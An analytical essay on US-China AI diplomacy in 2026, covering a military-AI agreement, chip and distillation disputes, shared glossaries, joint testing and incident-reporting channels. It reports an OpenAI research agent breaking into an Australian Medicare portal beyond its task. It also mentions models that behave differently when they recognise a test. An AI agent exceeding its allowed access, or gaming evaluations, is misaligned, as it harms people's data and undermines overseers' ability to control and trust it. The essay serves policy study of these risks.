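The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments confirm it, the agreement would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other kinds of force.

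He first described the agreement broadly, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He later described it more narrowly, saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and then that a human should be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle would violate the first version but perhaps not the later ones. It is also unclear what counts as involvement, since a person might plan an attack, approve each target or only be able to call it off.

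The Chinese account is less specific. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the official news report, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Xi may have accepted the point in conversation, but no text has been published, so Bessent's description is the only public basis for holding China to it.

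Even the broad version would restrict only how armed forces use AI, so each country could still build more powerful systems. Bessent said as much, telling CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He also said in the interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### Distillation and chips

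While officials prepared these agreements, the two countries were also in dispute over how China obtains advanced AI. On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web explained in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that the practice is common and not illegal in itself, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing products.

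Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The dispute makes it harder to exchange testing methods, because American officials who believe Chinese companies are copying American models will look closely at anything that might help those companies do so. Bucknall and colleagues had already warned that joint evaluations could help a rival improve its models.

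On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power without importing hardware. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute was still unresolved when the summit ended. The following week, Washington added Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba, to its export blacklist, according to a Caixin headline of 24 November.

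China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but Bessent said China was ordering few because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", though as the official defending the restrictions he had a reason to emphasise that lag.

China's efforts to make its own chips also affect how anyone could check a limit on AI development. If Chinese factories caught up, a registry of chips from American companies would miss a growing share of China's computing power, and Beijing would have to let outsiders count the chips made in China. Tighter export controls give China a stronger reason to develop that production. They also mean any Chinese offer to limit AI would come while Washington was already trying to hold Chinese AI back.

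Beijing can also apply pressure. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products require. The White House said in September that the two sides were still working to return shipments to appropriate levels, and they had not settled the matter by the Shenzhen summit.

### Whether either side has offered a development limit

Neither government has publicly offered the other a limit on AI development. They may have discussed one in private, but none appears in China's list of September outcomes, in the official Chinese report from Shenzhen or in Bessent's accounts of the talks.

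The nearest thing to an offer is Trump's remark to NBC after Shenzhen that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In September, by contrast, he had said he wanted no change at all. The phrase could mean a ban on certain systems, a voluntary test or only the incident channel. On the day of the NBC remark, he also told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

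Xi's calls for human control are compatible with a development limit, but he has not publicly named a level of capability or computing power at which China would stop if the United States stopped too. Abiri suggested a more modest next step in his Caixin commentary. He wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Such requirements could delay a release without limiting what companies build.

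Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have unfinished business from Shenzhen, including tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Neither government has announced plans to propose a limit on AI at the summit.

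## What shared AI terms, testing and incident reports could reveal

Shared terms, joint testing and incident reports could each help Washington or Beijing judge whether the other is willing to accept a limit on AI development. How much each step helps depends on how much it would disadvantage a government that intends to race ahead whatever it signs.

### Four beliefs behind a development limit

Any of four doubts could lead an official to expect the other side to reject or break a development limit, and cooperation may settle one without settling the others.

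The official may doubt that the other government considers advanced AI dangerous. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations and relied on documents written for domestic readers. They found at least moderate agreement between the two countries on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024 and note that the second Trump administration has avoided the word "safety".

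Even a government that fears AI may prefer winning the race to mutual limits, because it wants to control the most powerful systems itself. Qi Haotian, a contributor to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, thinks the military contest over AI is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because China and the United States both want to use the technology to change the balance in their own favour. If he is right, proof that each side fears AI would not be enough to make either stop racing.

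A third doubt is whether the government can control its companies. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its most capable models, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing one from public use. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington can stop a release when it wants to. But the order was meant to keep the models away from foreigners, so it isn't evidence that Washington would accept a limit for China's sake.

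Finally, the official may doubt that the other government's view will outlast its present leaders. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts that the official AI talks that began in Geneva in 2024 lapsed after one round when Trump returned to office. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, one of the main American documents that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, also ended with the change of administration.

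MacCarthy and Schonander point out that in the 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought the policy wise, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and form of the announcement. The statement is therefore evidence that both saw the danger, but not that either would give up something it wanted.

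### Agreeing on terms

A definition doesn't restrict anyone until a rule uses it, so a government that means to race ahead gives up almost nothing by agreeing on one. It also has good reasons to take part, because it can learn how its rival thinks and appear cooperative.

The longest-running work on AI terms is unofficial. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security between October 2019 and June 2026. Participants realised early on that without shared definitions they could not be sure what the other side meant, according to Brookings (2025), so each team began its own glossary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared the definitions their governments' agencies had published, rather than looking for a compromise definition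 of each term.

The American team published its first terms in August 2024 and had added ten more by January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Nine of the ten followed a session in Munich in February 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk there and that each side defined nine of them.

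Differences in how countries define AI terms can matter a great deal. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" in AI and proposed a broad one, covering any system that fails to pursue the objectives humans intended or that humans cannot effectively oversee. The American definition covers only situations in which humans cannot direct or oversee a system.

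In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, so the break-in would count as a loss of control under the Chinese definition. It is unclear whether it would under the American one, because OpenAI's staff might have been able to stop the agent if they had been watching. The Chinese paper also counts terrorists learning about weapons from AI as a loss of control. An American official who received a warning of "loss of control" from Beijing without further details might not know which kind of emergency it meant.

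The American glossary uses "catastrophic risk" only for events that would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of a country's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or habitable land immediately unusable. A fifth is roughly 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China. If the two governments used this definition to decide when to send a warning, they would hardly ever send one.

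Comparing definitions can show how experts in the other country see the dangers. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, said the work was "about understanding why we define things differently", according to China Daily. But neither team speaks for its government, and the American glossary states that none of its definitions are official.

Negotiators will still need such definitions if they ever write a limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban using more than 10^24 operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train an AI system, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Negotiators would have to agree on which operations count, including whether to count those a company uses when one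 AI system produces training data for another. A gap in the definition could let a company train a much stronger system without breaking the rule.

Accepting a definition therefore means giving something up once a limit is close. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and the American model gpt-oss-120B each took at least four times as much computing as the draft would allow. If a government officially accepted a definition that covered its own companies' best systems while both sides were seriously discussing a limit, it would be giving up room to cheat, and that would reveal far more than years of work on a glossary.

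### Four ways to test AI together

Testing can require little more of governments than agreeing on terms does, or more than most of them will accept. The table ranks four forms of testing from least to most demanding.

| Form of testing | What a state that means to race gives up | Would it take part? | What its rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | Little, and it gains the rival's methods | Yes | Which dangers its experts take seriously |
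| Jointly testing open models | Some embarrassment if its companies' models do badly | Probably | Whether both sides interpret the same results alike |
| Sharing results on its own unreleased models | Information about its position in the race | Perhaps, with selected results | How dangerous it thinks its next models are |
| Admitting foreign testers | Secrets about its best models | Very unlikely | Whether it accepts outside scrutiny where it matters most |

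Some techniques for testing a model also help to improve it, so a state that intends to race might be especially keen to exchange them. In that case, its enthusiasm should not reassure its rival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has suggested topics that seem less open to this abuse. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), they include evaluating loss-of-control risks, testing models that may behave differently once they recognise a test, and building isolated environments that can contain such models.

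Anyone can download an open model, so neither government needs the other's permission to test one. Testing together would let scientists from both countries see the same behaviour and argue about what it means. The burden would fall mostly on China, since almost all of its models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander note. If the United States supplied some of its own open models, joint testing would look less like an inspection of Chinese companies.

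Results on unreleased models reveal more because they show what a country's laboratories can already do. A dishonest government could, however, leave out its most dangerous model or alter the results. Once a model was released, a rival could partly check the report by running the same tests on the public version. A few reports that held up, including some unflattering ones, would be evidence of honesty. But this check would not work for models that a company uses only internally, which may be the ones a rival fears most.

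Admitting foreign testers would reveal the most, but governments have good reasons to refuse. Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. By July 2026, the US government was restricting the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, called Chinese access "politically radioactive". Even if the United States sincerely wanted mutual limits, it would have refused, because it could not be sure what China would do with the access. China should therefore infer little about American intentions from the refusal.

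Neutral testers might reduce the problem. Several governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to share research and improve testing. It would be an obvious place to look for such testers, but China was not among its initial members.

### Having a channel and using it

A state that intends to race gives up almost nothing by setting up an incident channel. It still has to decide what to send, and it may receive useful warnings from its rival. It might also send some honest warnings, because it too wants to avoid a war over an accident.

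An incident report reveals less about a government if its rival would have found out anyway. Suppose a government loses 4 points by admitting a failure, through embarrassment and lost secrets. It loses nothing if the failure stays hidden, but it loses 6 if the rival discovers it, because the rival also resents the concealment. The government then does better by reporting whenever the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. This would apply to a warning about an AI agent that has already disabled a Chinese power station, because Beijing would probably trace the agent.

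If the chance of discovery is only one in ten, hiding the failure carries an expected loss of 0.6. A government that reports it anyway, and loses 4 by doing so, must have another reason, perhaps that it wants the same warnings in return or thinks the danger too serious for secrecy. The report is good evidence that the government takes AI accidents seriously and that its companies tell it about them. It is weaker evidence that the government would stop developing AI, since a state racing to develop it might also value reliable warnings.

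*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells CNN's account of an AI failure in spring 2026. An American military analyst used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless.

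CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about the incident, which suggests that Washington had not privately told Beijing. If CNN's account is right, a private admission through an incident channel before the story appeared would have been highly informative. It would also have shown China how American forces use AI to identify targets, which is one reason a government might stay silent.

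Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing", in which the two sides would begin with limited information about incidents of concern, including those already in the news, and then share more. By discussing public incidents, officials could practise describing them and find out which details the other side needs, but they would learn nothing about each other's honesty.

### What disclosure cost in the Medicare case

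The Medicare breach shows how hard disclosure can be, even between allies. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, set out in order in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show where the delays occurred.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
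| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | At least 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 9 |

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for much of the first period. It found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A government cannot report incidents its companies have not noticed, so a lack of reports on an incident channel may reflect poor monitoring rather than bad faith.

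The following 29 days are harder to explain. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking what its agent had done, but it also had reasons to hesitate. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese learned of the breach, he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

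Australia was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Officials then took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

A rival government would be far less forgiving than a friendly one. If the United States admitted a failure, Beijing could cite it as evidence that American AI is unsafe, study the weakness, or suspect that the reported accident was really an attack. Washington could respond the same way to a Chinese admission. If a company took at least 29 days to tell a friendly government about a fairly minor breach, a prompt and voluntary report of a serious failure to a rival would be hard to dismiss as an empty gesture.

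### When evidence of danger changes the game

Shared tests and incident reports could also persuade a government that racing is worse for it than it had thought, even if they reveal nothing about either side's character.

An untrustworthy state with the payoffs used earlier gets 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from racing while its rival stops, 1 if both race and 0 if it stops alone. If racing by either side also brings some chance of a disaster that lowers both states' payoffs by 10, only mutual restraint avoids that risk.

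| Chance of disaster, as the state sees it | Payoff from mutual restraint | Payoff from racing while the rival stops | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | None (it always races) |
| 5% | 3 | 3.5 | None (it always races) |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

Once the state puts the chance of disaster above 10%, it prefers mutual restraint, so it is in a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The more dangerous it thinks AI is, the less it needs to trust its rival in order to stop. Learning about AI has made it a trustworthy type, which gives its rival good reason to trust it more, but only if the rival knows the state has changed its mind. A joint test is useful because each government's scientists can see the other side's reaction to the same result.

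But the same test can make racing more attractive. If it shows that an AI system would give its owner a much larger advantage, so that racing alone is worth 6 before accounting for the risk of disaster, the state prefers mutual restraint only when it puts that risk above 30%. The reaction to Claude Mythos illustrates both effects. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement of the model in April 2026 the turning point in the effort to restart talks with China. Two months later, Washington was blocking foreign access to the model.

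The effect of testing therefore depends on what the two countries choose to test. Evidence that people cannot reliably control an AI system gives either side a reason to stop, whereas evidence that the system is a powerful weapon for its owner gives them a reason to build one first. The topics Sheehan suggests mostly concern control, so they are better suited to reducing the incentive to race than contests over what the models can do.

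### How far small steps should lead

MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to remain modest. Technical experts would regularly exchange information on a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and dangerous errors, without bargaining over anything. They care who attends because of the Geneva talks, where the United States sent a technical team, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Like Sheehan, they favour parallel action, in which each country adopts whatever safety measures it thinks wise, regardless of what the other does.

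Such an exchange would be easy to start, and neither side could easily do serious harm by exploiting it. MacCarthy and Schonander also suggest that the two sides might discuss red lines and restrictions on releases later, once confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust". They do not explain how confidence-building would restore that trust. If neither side ever gives anything up, neither shows that it would make a sacrifice to keep a bargain. Their plan seems more likely to help by giving both governments a similar understanding of the danger than by building trust.

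Other proposals are more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Triolo thinks the talks could produce a way to manage crises, with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and military escalation. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is a suitable model yet. He thinks the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, so he would start with standards and guidelines.

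Scher and colleagues instead drafted a complete agreement first, then a series of stages leading to it from the present situation. Their agreement assumes little trust, so it relies on locating AI chips, bringing large groups of them into monitored facilities and checking what they are doing. Early stages that improved this monitoring would be useful even if neither government came to trust the other more. The main obstacle is that neither government has the political will for the final agreement today, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

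Sceptics think even small steps are dangerous. The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. On this view, China would exploit the exchange itself, so its stakes are not low. Blumenthal's worry is reasonable for methods that draw out a model's full abilities, but much less so for definitions or incident reports. Senators' views do not divide neatly by party. Andy Kim, another Democrat, was open to talks but wanted details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported them.

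Chinese experts have also proposed starting small. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua centre, recommends better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussions of testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. Her colleague Sun Chenghao recommends starting with less sensitive areas and hopes that working on shared risks will turn the two countries from "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers". His list includes disaster forecasting and smart agriculture. Cooperation in those areas would reveal even less about a development limit than cooperation on AI terms would.

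Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see advanced chips as the most consequential and easily checked test of sincerity in these talks. The logic of costly signals supports them, since a United States determined to win would hardly sell China the means to catch up. But a United States that wanted mutual limits might also refuse until it was confident that China wanted them too. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep export controls out of the AI talks, and talks on those terms are unlikely to produce the gesture that might most impress Beijing.

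### Rules at home as a signal

Each government could also show what it wants by regulating its own AI companies. Like other domestic reforms, this can be safer than a concession to another country. It is also closely related to the bargain, because a government that already makes its companies test for loss of control has accepted part of what a development limit would require.

AI rules differ in how risky they are to adopt alone and in how much they reveal about a government's motives. Requiring tests before a model's release takes some time and money, but it makes a country's own systems safer even if its rival does nothing. A country that alone caps how powerful its models may be could fall behind. Governments also regulate AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. They may want to control what chatbots tell citizens or, like Washington in June, to keep models out of foreign hands.

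China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* includes a passage on testing for loss of control. In the English version that Tsinghua's centre published, developers "will be required to conduct regular testing". The Chinese text beside it has no word for "required" and states only that developers regularly conduct tests. An American official who read only the English might think China has a stricter rule than it does.

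Enforcement would be more convincing. A government that delayed a leading company's best model over a danger the company disputed, while the other country was catching up, would show that it took the danger seriously and could control the company. Beijing could observe an American delay fairly easily, since American companies, journalists and legislators would argue about it in public. Washington would find it harder to tell whether regulators or technical problems had caused a Chinese delay. An American law would also reassure Beijing more than an executive order, which the next president can withdraw.

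### What should and should not move a sceptic

A sceptic should become more hopeful if either government did any of the following:

- It reported a serious AI failure that the other side had not discovered, with enough detail for the other side to check.
- It shared unflattering test results on an unreleased model, and the other side got similar results after the release.
- It delayed or stopped one of its own leading models because of a danger that its rival also recognised.
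- It named a level of capability or computing power at which it would stop if the other side did, and accepted definitions that covered its own best systems.
- It kept sending warnings during a dispute over chips or Taiwan, or after new leaders took office.

Support for a limit is also more convincing when the limit would hurt the side proposing it. China could welcome a pause while it was behind because a pause would hold back the leader. The same proposal would be more convincing if Chinese models had caught up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement they propose would give up the American technological lead, so an American offer on those terms would be strong evidence of sincere support.

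A sceptic should give no weight to the number of meetings, longer glossaries, successful test messages on the incident channel or further statements that humans must remain in control, because a state that meant to race could do all of this without slowing down. A warning about an accident that the other side has already suffered deserves little more weight. Months of silence on the channel should not reassure a sceptic either, since there may have been no incidents, or one side may have missed or hidden them.

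A government's refusal to admit foreign testers or share unreleased models is only weak evidence that it would not keep to mutual limits, because a government that wanted such limits might refuse too. Failure to do something easy is stronger evidence. If one government discovered that the other had known for weeks about a dangerous AI agent in its networks and sent no warning, it would have good reason to doubt that the other would keep a development limit.
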